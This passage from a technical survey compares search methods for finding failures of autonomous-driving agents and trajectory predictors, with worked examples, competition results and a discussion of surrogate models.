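The search found a failure on its fifth run, on road E. The sharpest bend on that road has a curvature of 0.022, and the car would have stayed on the road if that had been the only bend. The car fails because the bend follows one in the opposite direction, a combination that crossover produced from two roads the car had driven without failing. Crossover relies on a difficult stretch of road usually staying difficult when it is moved, and mutation relies on a small change to a road usually changing its score only a little.

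If the score were the crash count, all four starting roads would score zero. Both selections would then be random, and the search would only make random moves around its starting roads.

A jump causes less trouble, since selection uses only the order of the scores, not the gaps between them. But the search can still get stuck at curvatures just below a drop in the score. The agent that slows down once k reaches 0.022 has a peak error of 0.66 m just before that point and doesn't reach 0.66 m again until about k = 0.050. A mutation would have to raise the curvature by about 0.028 in one step to produce a road that scores higher.

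Genetic algorithms suit roads with roughly 5 to 50 parameters and budgets of at least a few hundred runs. If each run takes 35 seconds, simulating a starting population of 70 roads uses 41 minutes of a two-hour budget before the first selection.

### Genetic searches on roads

Gambi, Müller and Fraser published an early tool of this kind, AsFault, in 2019. According to Birchler and colleagues, its genetic algorithm refines virtual roads until the car leaves its lane, then reports the number of departures and the segments where they occurred. Knowing the segments helps a developer because most of a long road may have nothing to do with the failure.

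A search that has found one failure tends to find the same one again. Klück, Klampfl and Wotawa (2021), in *Automatic Generation of Challenging Road Networks for ALKS Testing*, measured this with a genetic algorithm that moved seven Bézier control points. The driving agent was a planner that knew the whole road, and a drive failed when more than 95% of the car was over the side or centre line. The researchers compared three versions:

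| Version | Population | Time per session | Failures in each session | Average distance between failing roads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep searching after a failure | 25 | 5,000 s | 13, 47, 29, 30 | 2 to 8 |
| Restart from random roads after each failure | 25 | 5,000 s | 2, 2, 1, 3 | 84 to 120 |
| Restart from mostly valid roads | 15 | 10,000 s | 4, 6 | 59 to 74 |

The distance is the Fréchet distance, which measures how far apart two curves get when traced together from start to end. An average of 2 to 8 on a 200 m map means the first version mostly found near-copies. Restarting produced different roads, but only one failure for every 177 roads generated. A new population took only about 7% of a session, so most of the time went on working towards the next failure from scratch. Klück and colleagues credit the third version with more distinct failures, but it also ran for twice as long.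 It found 2.5 per 5,000 seconds, compared with 2.0 for the second version, a small difference given that there were only six sessions.

Moghadam and colleagues used a tool called Deeper to test a genetic algorithm, two evolution strategies and particle swarm optimisation, again on BeamNG.AI. This agent is rule-based, though they describe it as a neural network. One evolution strategy chose the next 70 roads from the 70 current ones and 30 new ones. The other chose them only from 100 new ones, so it could lose its best road. Particle swarm optimisation keeps each road moving through the parameter space and pulls it towards its own best earlier version and the best road found so far.

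The researchers used both set-ups from the 2021 competition. With five hours and no speed limit, the evolution strategy that kept old roads found at least twice as many failures as any competition entry. With two hours and a limit of 70 km/h, it lost this lead. Frenetic came out ahead in 73 of the 100 pairings of each of its ten sessions with each of the strategy's ten, but the difference was not statistically significant. Frenetic's failures were more varied in every pairing, in both set-ups.

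The starting roads make these results hard to interpret. A tenth of them came from an earlier five-hour search, from which the researchers kept only roads where more than half the car had left the lane. The two-hour sessions therefore began with results from extra simulation, which the competition entries didn't have. But Moghadam and colleagues say they gave the same starting roads to Deeper's older algorithm, which still often found at most one failure in two hours. The older algorithm also tried to keep roads short, which may have led it to find fewer failures.

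### CMA-ES

The covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, or CMA-ES, replaces the population with a bell-shaped cloud of possible roads. The cloud has a centre m, a step size σ and a matrix C that describes its shape. In each generation the program:

1. draws several roads from a normal distribution with mean m and covariance σ²C;
2. runs and ranks them;
3. moves m to a weighted average of the best half;
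4. stretches C in the directions that led to good roads;
5. raises σ if recent moves of the centre point the same way, and lowers it if they cancel out.

In the one-bend example, suppose the centre is k = 0.018, the step size is 0.004 and the draws are 0.014, 0.017, 0.021 and 0.023. The best two, 0.023 and 0.021, get weights of 0.8 and 0.2, so the new centre is 0.0226. Much of the next cloud then lies beyond the failure threshold at 0.025.

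The covariance matrix is useful when parameters need to change together. On the four-segment roads, the error rises fastest when one segment's curvature increases and the previous segment's decreases. A genetic algorithm that changes one parameter at a time has to find these two changes separately. CMA-ES learns the pairing from the roads with the highest errors and then tends to change both curvatures at once.

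The method assumes that the score has an overall trend across the cloud, but small bumps don't matter. Nor does the size of a jump, because the method uses only ranks. On a plateau the ranking is arbitrary, so the centre drifts. The cloud has only one centre, so the search usually settles on one kind of failure, and the tester has to restart it elsewhere to find others. Near a validity limit, up to half of the draws may be invalid.

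CMA-ES suits roughly 5 to 100 parameters. With nine parameters, the usual setting is ten roads per generation, so 300 runs allow 30 generations. Its covariance matrix then has 45 distinct numbers, and a short search may end before estimating them well. CMA-ES doesn't appear in the entry descriptions in the reports on the 2021, 2023 and 2024 road competitions, so its performance on roads must largely be inferred from other problems.

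### Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation spends more computation on choosing each road so that it needs fewer runs. It fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the score of a new road and gives the uncertainty of that prediction. The model assumes that similar roads have similar scores. A common choice for the correlation between the scores of two roads a distance D apart is

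exp(−D²/2ℓ²),

where the length scale ℓ sets how quickly the similarity fades. Let R hold the correlations among the roads already driven, r their correlations with a new road, and y their scores. If the scores have mean a and standard deviation b before any runs, then the prediction for the new road and its variance are

a + rᵀR⁻¹(y − a) and b²(1 − rᵀR⁻¹r).

Suppose the tester has driven bends of curvature 0.010 and 0.020, with errors of 0.30 and 0.60 m, and sets a = 0.45 m, b = 0.30 m and ℓ = 0.010.

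| Next bend | Predicted error | Standard deviation | Chance of reaching 0.75 m | Expected improvement on 0.60 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.66 m | 0.12 m | 23% | 0.084 m |
| 0.030 | 0.63 m | 0.22 m | 29% | 0.104 m |

The prediction at 0.030 is lower but less certain, so the true score could exceed it by more. Expected improvement is the average amount by which the new road would beat the best one so far, counting a worse result as zero. Both measures favour 0.030. The true error there is 0.90 m, so the third run fails.

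On a plateau, the model predicts similar scores everywhere but remains uncertain far from the roads already driven. The search therefore spreads its runs out, which is more useful than wandering. Jumps are harder to handle because a smooth model may predict scores that are too high on one side and too low on the other. If the program responds by shortening ℓ, each run gives information only about roads very similar to the one driven.

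Adding parameters weakens the model in the same way. Suppose every parameter runs from 0 to 1 and ℓ = 0.3. At the typical distance between two random roads, the correlation is about 0.40 with one parameter and 0.0002 with nine. The method therefore works best with up to about ten parameters, or more if only a few of them matter, and with tens to a few hundred runs.

### Keeping the best road of each kind

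Quality-diversity search looks for many different high-scoring roads instead of one. The tester chooses a few features, such as the sharpest curvature and the number of times the road switches between left and right turns, and divides each into intervals. This produces a grid of cells called a feature map. The program changes a road from the map, runs the driving agent on the new road and finds the cell that matches the new road's features. If that cell is empty or holds a road with a lower score, the program stores the new road there.

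We can apply this to the roads from the genetic example, dividing the sharpest curvature at 0.010 and 0.020.

| Number of reversals | Sharpest curvature below 0.010 | From 0.010 to just below 0.020 | 0.020 and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | empty | F (0.54 m) | C (0.60 m) |
| 1 | D (0.15 m) | empty | empty |
| 2 | empty | B (0.40 m) | E (0.76 m) |

Road F replaced A, which had the same features and a lower score. The genetic algorithm discarded B and D, but the map keeps both because no other road in their cells has a higher score. A later mutation of B could lead to a new kind of failure that the genetic algorithm would probably miss.

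The method compares scores only within a cell, so a jump in score between two cells doesn't affect which roads it keeps. On a plateau it can't improve a cell, but it still explores by filling empty ones. It relies on the features being related to why the agent fails. If they aren't, it will collect roads that look different but cause the same failure.

The number of road parameters matters less than the number of cells. Two features with ten intervals each give 100 cells, which a search of 1,000 runs can cover well. Four such features give 10,000 cells, and 300 runs could fill at most 3% of them.

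### Looking for the jump itself

DeepJanus, the tool Riccio and Tonella used to find their pairs of similar roads, searches for the border between passing and failing, whereas the other methods in this section search for roads on which the agent fails. Each member of DeepJanus's population is a pair of roads.

The program starts from a road on which the agent passes, copies it and changes one of the two copies. One of its two goals is to bring the pair to the border between passing and failing. It gives each road a margin, positive if the car stays in its lane and negative if it leaves, and minimises the product of the two margins. If the product is zero or negative, the program sets the score to −1. In the one-bend example, a bend of k has a margin of 0.75 − 30k metres. Bends of 0.020 and 0.022 have margins of 0.15 and 0.09 m, and a product of 0.0135. Raising the second bend to 0.024 lowers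 the product to 0.0045, and raising it to 0.026 makes it negative. Minimising the product also moves a pair back towards the border when both roads fail. Bends of 0.027 and 0.029, for example, have a product of 0.0072, and making either one gentler reduces it.

The second goal is to maximise

distance to the nearest pair in the archive − c × distance between the pair's own two roads,

where the archive stores the border pairs found so far and c is a weight. The first term spreads pairs along the border, and the second brings the two roads of a pair closer together. When a new border pair is very similar to an archived one, the program keeps whichever has the closer roads. It also replaces some of the worst pairs with fresh ones in case the search gets stuck.

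Riccio and Tonella used 12 pairs of roads and 100 generations, changing one road in each pair per generation by moving control points 1 to 6 m. If the program reuses old results, the whole search takes about 1,200 runs, or nearly 12 hours at 35 seconds each.

On average, the passing roads at the border were further from a straight road for the well-trained agent than for the one trained on a single wavy road, at 56.0 against 52.9 on the researchers' distance measure. The failing roads differed less, at 57.2 against 55.6, and that difference was not statistically significant. The researchers also showed people 100 pairs of roads, one from each agent's border, with two people judging each pair. Both people thought the worse agent's road was easier to drive in 79 pairs, and the better agent's road in 9.

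DeepJanus needs a graded margin to reach the border between passing and failing roads. With only a crash count, it couldn't tell which of two passing roads was closer to failing. Once it has found a pair of roads, one passing and one failing, a tester can locate the jump between them more precisely using only pass/fail verdicts, by repeatedly halving the gap as with a single bend. This works only if the roads in between are valid and the simulator always gives the same result for the same road.

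### The competitions from 2021 to 2024

The road competitions gave different search tools the same agents, simulator and time. *SBST Tool Competition 2021* (Panichella, Gambi and colleagues, 2021) describes the first one, whose only agent was BeamNG.AI, driving in BeamNG.tech. The organisers ran each tool five times for five hours, with no speed limit and a failure tolerance of 0.95, and ten times for two hours, with a limit of 70 km/h and a tolerance of 0.85.

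Four of the five entries used evolutionary search: Frenetic, an early version of Deeper, and two versions of the Bézier tool from Klück and colleagues' group. Of those two versions, GABExploit aimed for many failures and GABExplore for varied roads. The fifth entry, Swat, joined random straights and turns without using results from earlier drives, so it is the closest to a random baseline.

Frenetic and GABExploit found at least ten times as many failures as the other three tools. Those three averaged fewer than two failures in two hours and fewer than three in five hours, so two of the guided tools did no better than Swat in practice. GABExploit's results varied widely, with over 120 failures in one session and none in others. Frenetic was consistent and found the most varied failures, even though about a quarter of its roads were invalid, mostly because of sharp turns. Group MMM point out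 that the organisers compared the number and variety of failures but did not rank the tools.

The 2022 and 2023 editions each drew six entries, according to Biagiola and colleagues. In 2023 the organisers introduced a feature map, following earlier work on quality-diversity search, but used it to score the tools instead of to guide a search. They measured four features over the 30 m of road before and after each failure:

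- how many directions the road covers;
- its maximum curvature;
- how much the steering angle varies;
- how close the car drives to the lane edge.

Each feature had ten intervals. A tool's score on one agent was the average number of cells it filled per session, divided by the number that all tools filled in all sessions. Its final score was the sum of its scores on BeamNG.AI and Dave-2.

In 2024, Biagiola and Klikovits kept the agents, three-hour budget, speed limits and tolerances. Half of the score on each agent now came from the feature map, a quarter from the share of failure clusters reached, and a quarter from how evenly the failures were spread over the clusters. The final score was the average of the two agents' scores.

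| Year and tool | How it generates roads | Failures of BeamNG.AI | Failures of Dave-2 | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 CRAG | Combinations of segment lengths and curvatures | 43.3 | 6.0 | 0.222 |
| 2023 RIGAA | Reinforcement learning with evolutionary search | 30.3 | 4.2 | 0.151 |
| 2023 WOGAN | Trained neural network | 22.8 | 0.4 | 0.070 |
| 2023 EvoMBT | Systematic coverage of a state-machine model | 13.5 | 1.4 | 0.062 |
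| 2023 RoadSign | Varied starting roads, then evolutionary-style optimisation of several goals | 1.8 | 2.4 | 0.040 |
| 2023 Spirale | Search-based generation | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.006 |
| 2024 CRAG | Combinations, then search within each | 41.2 | 16.8 | 0.41 |
| 2024 AmbieGenVAE | Evolutionary search in a learned encoding | 48.8 | 2.3 | 0.24 |
| 2024 OptAngle | Search over angles between segments | 167.2 | 3.0 | 0.13 |

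The failure counts are averages per three-hour session, and the final scores aren't comparable between years.

The 2023 coverage scores for the two agents appear to be swapped in the published table. WOGAN is listed with a coverage of 0.064 on Dave-2, where it averaged 0.4 failures, and 0.006 on BeamNG.AI, where it averaged 22.8. Swapping the columns makes every tool's coverage roughly proportional to its failure count and leaves the final scores unchanged. So in 2023, ranking the tools by diversity gave almost the same order as ranking them by failure count would have. The map can still show repetition. In 2024, OptAngle found many similar failures of BeamNG.AI, so its map coverage was only 0.05, compared with 0.13 for AmbieGenVAE.

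CRAG finished ahead of AmbieGenVAE in the 2024 competition because its tests for Dave-2 were more diverse, scoring 0.54 against AmbieGenVAE's 0.18. AmbieGenVAE was slightly ahead on BeamNG.AI.

### CRAG and systematic coverage

CRAG, by Arcaini and Cetinkaya, uses combinatorial testing, which divides each choice into a few options and tests every combination of options for each set of k choices. *ComOpT* (2021) applies this method to traffic, with choices such as weather, road type and the car's manoeuvre, and excludes impossible combinations such as a left turn on a straight road. The same procedure works for road shapes.

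Suppose a road has four segments, and each can turn left (L), go straight (S) or turn right (R). There are 81 patterns, but these nine include every pair of options for every two segments:

LLLL, LSSR, LRRS, SLSS, SSRL, SRLR, RLRR, RSLS, RRSL.

In the 2024 version of CRAG, combinatorial testing covers the high-level road patterns, and a search samples the exact lengths and curvatures within each one. The tool therefore can't spend the whole session on one failing road, as a genetic algorithm might.

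CRAG's results are strongest where failures are rare. In 2024, Dave-2 failed on about 8.5% of CRAG's valid roads, compared with about 1% for each of the other two tools. This is likely because Dave-2 rarely leaves the lane, so the share of the car outside the lane gives a search little guidance, while CRAG covers patterns and doesn't need that guidance. BeamNG.AI, which fails more easily, failed on 46% of the valid roads from OptAngle's guided search and only 14% of CRAG's.

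These results favour spreading the search out, but they don't show that systematic coverage beats guidance. CRAG combines coverage with search, and the competitions did not test either part alone. EvoMBT also relied on systematic coverage, and in 2023 it found fewer failures in both agents than RIGAA, which used guided search. How a tool divides roads into patterns may matter as much as how thoroughly it covers those patterns. The ranking rule also rewards variety, which a tool built on coverage is likely to produce. A tester could measure what coverage contributes by giving CRAG's patterns random geometry and comparing the results with those from fully random roads drawn from the same ranges.

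### What a larger search costs

A search takes more runs when it varies other conditions along with the road. *PerturbationDrive* (Leonhard, Lambertenghi and Stocco, 2026) describes a tool that searches over roads and camera disturbances such as noise, blur and fog. The four parameters of a test are the number of turns, the average curvature, the type of disturbance and its strength.

Types of disturbance have no natural order, so a small change in type would be meaningless in the search. Leonhard and colleagues therefore ranked 49 disturbances by how much they harmed Dave-2's driving, testing each at five strengths on ten roads. These tests alone took 2,450 drives. The ranking makes the score smoother on average, but the order may be wrong for another agent or kind of road.

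By default, the tool uses an evolutionary algorithm with a population of 75 for 50 generations. Leonhard and colleagues say this takes up to 7,500 evaluations of 30 simulated seconds each, or 62.5 hours in real time on one simulator. Multiplying 75 by 50 gives only 3,750 evaluations, or about 31 hours, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. It also doesn't report how many failures the search finds, so it gives no evidence that the search is worth the simulation time. Because only two numbers describe the road, the search can't control the position or order of the bends.

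### Choosing a method

A tester can start by running 100 random valid roads, which takes about an hour. If several of them fail, random sampling may supply enough failures, and quality-diversity search can add variety. If none fail but their graded scores differ, a guided search can use those differences to choose new roads. If nearly all the scores are equal, the tester should choose a better proxy or cover the space systematically before trying a more complex search.

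The numbers of parameters and runs in the table are rules of thumb for a graded score, not measured limits.

| Method | Choose it when | On a plateau | At a jump | Parameters | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Failures are common, or a baseline is needed | Unaffected | Unaffected | Any number | At least 3 divided by the failure rate |
| Combinatorial coverage | Scores are flat and roads divide into clear patterns | Continues through the patterns | Unaffected | Up to about 20 choices with a few options each | Tens to hundreds |
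| Genetic algorithm | Parts of roads can be recombined | Wanders at random | Can get stuck below a drop | 5 to 50 | Hundreds to thousands |
| CMA-ES | Parameters are continuous and work together | Drifts | Ignores its size but can get stuck below a drop | 5 to 100 | Hundreds to thousands |
| Bayesian optimisation | Each run is slow and the score is fairly smooth | Spreads its runs out | Predicts badly nearby | Up to about 10 | Tens to a few hundred |
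| Quality-diversity search | Many kinds of failure are wanted | Fills new cells | Affects only comparisons within a cell | Any number, with 2 or 3 features | About 10 per cell |
| Paired search, as in DeepJanus | The border of failure is wanted | Needs a graded margin to find the border | Closes in on it | 5 to 50 | About 1,000 or more |

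## A complete case of bending mapped roads to break trajectory predictors

When a road has only a few parameters and each test is quick, a search can try every setting on a list. Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Vehicle trajectory prediction works, but not everywhere*, used this approach to test trajectory predictors, which are neural networks that forecast where a car will go. Each predictor receives a map of the lanes and two seconds of recorded movement by the car and its neighbours, and outputs the car's path for the next three seconds.

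The test is open loop because a predictor doesn't drive. The predictor makes only one forecast, whereas on a real road it would forecast again a moment later. Once the other driver had begun to turn, the recorded movement would show the turn. A failure here is a predicted path that leaves the road, which is much less serious than a car leaving its lane.

The scenes come from Argoverse, a dataset that covers 290 km of lanes in Pittsburgh and Miami.

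### Three ways to bend a road

The method puts the car at the origin, facing along the x-axis, and shifts every point on the map sideways:

new y = y + f(x − b).

The function f is zero for negative inputs, so the road changes only beyond the border b, which is 5 m ahead of the car. There are three choices of f:

- A smooth turn shifts the road by α₂x^α₃ for the first α₁ metres, then continues in a straight line at the slope it has reached.
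- A double turn subtracts a copy of the same turn that starts β₂ metres later, so the road returns to its old heading.
- A ripple shifts the road by γ₁(1 − cos(2πγ₂x)).

The table applies the example settings that Bahari and colleagues illustrate to a straight road.

| Function | Setting | Effect on a straight road |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth turn | α₁ = 10 m, α₂ = 0.002, α₃ = 3 | Turns by 31 degrees |
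| Double turn | The same, with β₂ = 10 m | Ends 6 m to one side |
| Ripple | γ₁ = 6 m, γ₂ = 0.017 per metre | Swings 12 m out and back every 59 m |

For the smooth turn, the shift 10 m past the border is 0.002 × 10³ = 2 m, and the slope there is 0.6. Another 10 m on, 25 m ahead of the car, the shift is 2 + 0.6 × 10 = 8 m. The tightest radius is 12.7 m.

Shifting points sideways narrows the road, so a 3.5 m lane is 3.0 m across after the 31-degree turn. It also makes the ripple begin abruptly, with curvature jumping from zero to 0.068 per metre at the border.

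### The same approach at a lower speed

The road behind the car stays unchanged because the car's recorded movement has to fit it. This also makes the test hard. In most Argoverse scenes, according to Bahari and colleagues, a predictor can infer much of what comes next from the recorded movement. For example, a car halfway round a corner will probably keep turning. But the predictor can infer almost nothing about a new bend 5 m ahead from the recorded movement, so it has to use the map.

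However, the recorded speed may now be unrealistic, because a driver who could see a bend of 12.7 m radius wouldn't approach it at 15 m/s. Bahari and colleagues therefore apply the friction formula, with a coefficient of 0.7, to the tightest point of the new road. This gives a maximum speed, which is 9.3 m/s for the example bend. If the car was faster than that, they slow down its whole recorded approach.

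Bahari and colleagues also tested the fast approaches without this correction. The share of scenes with an off-road prediction rose from 85% to 92% for LaneGCN, one of the predictors, and from 1% to 3% for a rule-based controller. They conclude that the speed limit is necessary to keep the scenes feasible. The limit is sensible, but the small differences suggest the main result hardly depends on it.

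### A score that moves in steps

Let m be the share of predicted points that lie off the road, according to a map mask that marks each place as drivable or not. The search minimises

(1 − m)².

This is 1 when the whole path is on the road and 0 when the whole path is off it. Squaring doesn't change which road scores best, so the search is equivalent to maximizing m.

m can change only in steps because it is a count divided by a total. Suppose a predictor outputs 30 points, one every tenth of a second, that continue straight ahead at the car's current speed. The drivable area extends 4 m to each side of the car. On the example bend, the predicted path leaves the road 18.3 m ahead, 11 points are off the road, and the score is (1 − 11/30)² = 0.40. Raising α₂ from 0.002 to 0.003 sharpens the turn from 31 to 42 degrees but leaves the score at 0.40. The road curves away sooner, but the speed limit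 also falls to 8.4 m/s, so the same 11 points are off the road. On gentle bends, every point is on the road and the score stays at 1.

### Why brute force won

Bahari and colleagues tried 60 settings per scene and kept the worst. They also ran three guided searches against LaneGCN. One was a tree-structured Parzen estimator, which models high-scoring and low-scoring settings separately and favours new settings that resemble the high-scoring ones.

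| Search | Scenes with an off-road prediction | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 66% | 4.2 |
| Tree-structured Parzen estimator | 45% | 12.1 |
| Genetic algorithm | 45% | 25.0 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 40% | 17.5 |

Their explanation is that the guided methods searched a continuous space, which is much larger than a list of fixed settings, and needed a lot of computing time. The stepped score probably hindered these methods too. Failures were also concentrated among the sharpest bends, so a list that always includes sharp bends will do well.

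This isn't strong evidence against guided search, because the methods didn't choose from the same settings. But it shows that a tester with two to four parameters should try a plain list of settings first, although a closed-loop simulator would need about 35 minutes to run 60 settings for a single scene.

### Two scenes in three

The next table gives the percentage of scenes in which at least one predicted point was off the road. The "any bend" column uses the worst bend found for each scene, and the last column gives the average share of points off the road on those bends.

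| Model | Original | Smooth turn | Double turn | Ripple | Any bend | Points off the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaneGCN | 1% | 40% | 60% | 62% | 66% | 23% |
| WIMP | 1% | 46% | 50% | 58% | 63% | 22% |
| DATF | 2% | 77% | 76% | 80% | 82% | 43% |
| Rule-based controller | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

More than 90% of the off-road predictions on the original scenes came from errors in the map mask, so the predictors looked almost perfect before the roads changed. DATF did worst even though its developers trained it with a loss meant to keep predictions on the road.

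The 66% is the share of scenes in which at least one of 60 bends made LaneGCN predict at least one point off the road, not the chance that a new bend will do so. But the total includes scenes that almost no bend could break, such as those with a stationary car. Excluding these scenes raises the figures to 81% for LaneGCN, 82% for WIMP and 99% for DATF.

The three networks also output several possible paths, so the researchers had to choose one from each. For LaneGCN, they took the most probable path. WIMP and DATF don't give probabilities, so the researchers took the path closest to the true one, which favors those two networks. The small gap between LaneGCN and WIMP therefore means little.

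### What the rule-based controller proves

The controller follows the centre of the lane, and a simple model of a car's steering keeps its path physically possible. The controller's score of zero shows that such a car could stay on each bent road at the reduced speed, so neither the road nor the speed made it impossible for the networks to do the same.

A program that follows the lane will stay on the road even if it picks the wrong turning or speed, so staying on the road doesn't prove that the controller is a good predictor. *Stay on Track* (Hallgarten, Kisa and colleagues, 2023) tested an even simpler rule, which moves the car along the lane at a few fixed accelerations. On bent roads, at most 1.1% of its predictions, weighted by probability, left the road. But on ordinary roads its best prediction was 2.41 m from the true path on average, compared with 0.65 m for LaneGCN.

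The controller also doesn't show that anyone would build these roads, so Bahari and colleagues looked for real places that resembled them. They took 20,000 random map squares, each 200 m across, from each of New York, Paris, Hong Kong and New Mexico. LaneGCN's map encoder turned every square into 128 numbers, and for each bent road they retrieved the ten real squares with the most similar numbers. LaneGCN predicted off-road paths at some of the retrieved locations in all four places, including South Street in New York.

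These examples show that such failures are not limited to invented roads. They don't show how common the failures are, because the search picked the closest matches out of 80,000 squares, the matches were only partial, and LaneGCN handled some of them correctly. The map data also has no recorded drivers, so nobody knows what path a real car would have taken.

### A shared weakness

If each network had its own odd blind spots, a road that fooled one would seldom fool another. Bahari and colleagues kept the roads that had broken one model and gave them to the other two. LaneGCN's roads broke WIMP in 61% of cases and DATF in 82%. WIMP's roads broke LaneGCN in 63%. DATF's roads transferred less well, at 44% for LaneGCN and 46% for WIMP, probably because DATF also fails on easier bends. (These rates leave out scenes that the first model survived, so they aren't directly comparable with the 66%.)

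The researchers suspect that the networks mostly extend the car's past movement and make too little use of the map. Hallgarten and colleagues tested a simple remedy by retraining LaneGCN without the past movement. Its off-road probability, the total probability it gives to paths that leave the road, rose from 38.2% to 54.7% on single turns and from 63.9% to 68.6% on double turns. Reliance on past movement therefore can't be the whole explanation. A network trained on few sharp bends may handle them poorly even when the map is nearly its only input.

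In *Path Diffuser*, Lee, Karthikeyan and colleagues (2025) found something similar in a traffic generator that receives no past movement. One version still produced straight paths on bent roads, which they attribute to the compressed form in which it stores paths.

Bahari and colleagues reduced LaneGCN's failures on bent roads by training it for another ten passes over a mixture of original and bent scenes. At full bending strength, the share of predicted points off the road fell from 23% to 14%, and the share of failing scenes fell from 66% to 46%. Average error on the original scenes stayed at 1.35 m. However, the same three functions generated the bent roads for both training and testing.

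### Building the road into the predictor

Later researchers reused the bent roads as a benchmark. Rahimi and Alahi trained predictors with their graded off-road penalty and measured how far the predicted points strayed beyond the road, summed over each path. On bent roads, this total fell from 4.16 to 1.69 for Wayformer on Argoverse 2, a newer version of the dataset, but only from 1.19 to 1.01 for AutoBots.

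Changing the coordinates worked much better. Hallgarten and colleagues describe every position by its distance along a lane and its offset from the centre, so a bent lane is straight in the network's input. They retrained LaneGCN in these coordinates without changing its design. Its off-road probability fell from 63.9% to 3.5% on double turns and from 61.2% to 2.9% on ripples.

Abouelazm, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Boundary-Guided Trajectory Prediction for Road Aware and Physically Feasible Autonomous Driving*, went further. For each direction the car may take, their program traces the left and right edges of the road. The network outputs a weight w between 0 and 1 for each pair of edge points, and the path goes through

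w × left point + (1 − w) × right point.

A second output sets the car's acceleration, and a steering rule turns the two outputs into a path that a car could drive. Abouelazm and colleagues tested this on 100 scenes, with 18 versions of each type of bend, and 1.0% of the predicted paths left the road, compared with 66% for HPTR, the predictor they had modified. They trace the remaining failures to small errors in smoothing the edges. HPTR's 66% matches LaneGCN's by coincidence, since Bahari and colleagues count scenes rather than paths.

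Most of this result follows from the formula. With w = 0.5, the path runs midway between the edges. If the search moves both edges 8 m to the left, the same weight moves the path 8 m to the left. The network can therefore stay on the road without detecting the bend, so the benchmark no longer tests whether the network has learned to use the map.

A predicted path can also stay on the road and still end in the wrong place. On bent roads, the most probable path from LaneGCN in lane coordinates ended more than 2 m from the expected endpoint in 70% to 86% of scenes, compared with 54% on ordinary roads. The original LaneGCN missed by that much in 94% to 96% of scenes on bent roads. The expected endpoint is a guess, because nobody drove the bent roads. Hallgarten and colleagues estimated it by bending the real driver's path along with the map and reducing the speed where necessary.

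Real U-turns avoid this problem. Abouelazm and colleagues tested HPTR on left U-turns, a manoeuvre absent from the training data. The best of its six predictions ended 20.2 m from the true endpoint on average, and adding the road edges cut this to 3.8 m. These roads had not been bent, so the edges do more than mask the failure on bent roads. But with or without the edges, HPTR missed the endpoint by more than 2 m on every U-turn. Across the whole dataset, the edges raised the share of such misses from 26% to 30%.

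A low off-road rate can also be misleading. In the tests by Lee and colleagues, one version had the lowest rate on bent roads, 4.98%, largely because most of its cars hardly moved. Its cars ended 2.48 m from the lane centre on average, up from 1.63 m on the original roads. When the generator also received candidate paths drawn along the lanes, the average distance rose only from 1.37 to 1.52 m, although the off-road rate was slightly higher, at 5.40%.

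Holding back real roads from training gives a more direct test of whether a predictor can use an unfamiliar map. In *ControlledShifts*, Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) group about 45,000 recorded scenes by the structure of their lane networks, train on most of the groups and test on the most distinctive ones. Every test scene has a real driver's path to compare with the prediction. But the tester can't control the road's shape, and a distinctive layout isn't necessarily a sharp bend. One of their held-back examples is a fast, straight road with few crossings.

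## Saving simulator runs with learned predictors and cheaper simulators

A search that drives the agent on every road it considers spends nearly all its time in the simulator. A surrogate can reduce that time by predicting the outcome of each drive from the road parameters, so the tester simulates only the most promising roads. The Gaussian process in Bayesian optimisation is one such surrogate. The tester can also run some of the roads in a simpler, faster simulator.

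### The surrogate loop

Consider again the agent that slows down for bends from k = 0.022, where its peak cross-track error drops from 30k to 13.3k metres. Valid bends go up to k = 0.069. A surrogate loop can get past the drop as follows:

1. Run some roads. The tester runs bends of 0.010, 0.015 and 0.020 and records errors of 0.30, 0.45 and 0.60 m.
2. Fit a predictor. A straight line through the three results gives 30k.
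3. Search the predictor. The program can score thousands of bends in a moment. The highest prediction is 2.07 m, for the sharpest valid bend, 0.069.
4. Run the best candidate. The real error is 0.92 m, and the agent fails.
5. Refit. A straight line no longer fits all the results, so the program fits a more flexible curve and returns to step 3.

The predicted error was more than twice the real one, but the agent did fail on that road. Predicting the failure correctly was partly luck. If the sharpest valid bend had been 0.050, the same line would have predicted an error of 1.50 m, but the real error would have been 0.67 m and the car would have passed.

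### How a search exploits the predictor's mistakes

A search looks for the road with the highest prediction, which is often a road whose score the surrogate has overestimated. Suppose the real peak errors on 1,000 random roads average 0.40 m, with a standard deviation of 0.10 m. The surrogate's mistakes also have a standard deviation of 0.10 m and are unrelated to the real errors. The predictions then have a standard deviation of 0.14 m, and the highest of them will be about 0.86 m, well over the failure limit of 0.75 m. If a is the standard deviation of the real errors and b that of the mistakes, the share of this excess over the average that is real is

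a²/(a² + b²),

which here is one half. The real error on the chosen road is therefore about 0.63 m, and the car passes. With a million candidates, the highest prediction rises to about 1.09 m but the real error only to about 0.74 m. A guided search can do worse still, because it moves towards unusual roads where the surrogate has little data and makes larger mistakes.

In their traffic tests, Sorokin and colleagues included a search that used a surrogate model to predict each candidate's score. It skipped the simulator whenever the predicted score, plus or minus the model's average error, lay entirely on one side of the failure limit. In a scenario where another car cuts in ahead of the agent, this search evaluated an average of 825 candidates per session but found only 88 confirmed failures. A search that simulated every candidate evaluated 320 and found 129. In the other two scenarios,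 using the surrogate more than doubled the number of failures found.

Training several surrogates and averaging their predictions reduces these mistakes. If ten surrogates made independent mistakes, averaging would reduce the standard deviation of the mistakes from 0.10 to 0.03 m. The highest of the 1,000 predictions would then be about 0.74 m, and the real error on that road would be about 0.71 m. In practice the gain is smaller, because surrogates trained on the same roads share many of their mistakes.

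The spread of the ten predictions also roughly measures uncertainty. A tester who wants few wasted runs can subtract the spread from the average before ranking the roads, while one who wants to explore can add it.

The tester has to run the simulator regularly in any case. If the search picks a road because the surrogate overestimated its score, the run corrects the surrogate for that road. But a tester who runs only the roads with the highest predicted scores will miss those where the agent fails despite a low prediction. Including a few random roads in each round gives the tester a chance to find them.

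### When a surrogate pays for itself

Let p be the share of roads that fail without the surrogate, and q the share that fail among the roads it selects. Finding M failures takes about M/p runs without the surrogate and M/q with it. If collecting training data takes n runs and fitting takes as long as f runs, the surrogate saves time when

M(1/p − 1/q) > n + f.

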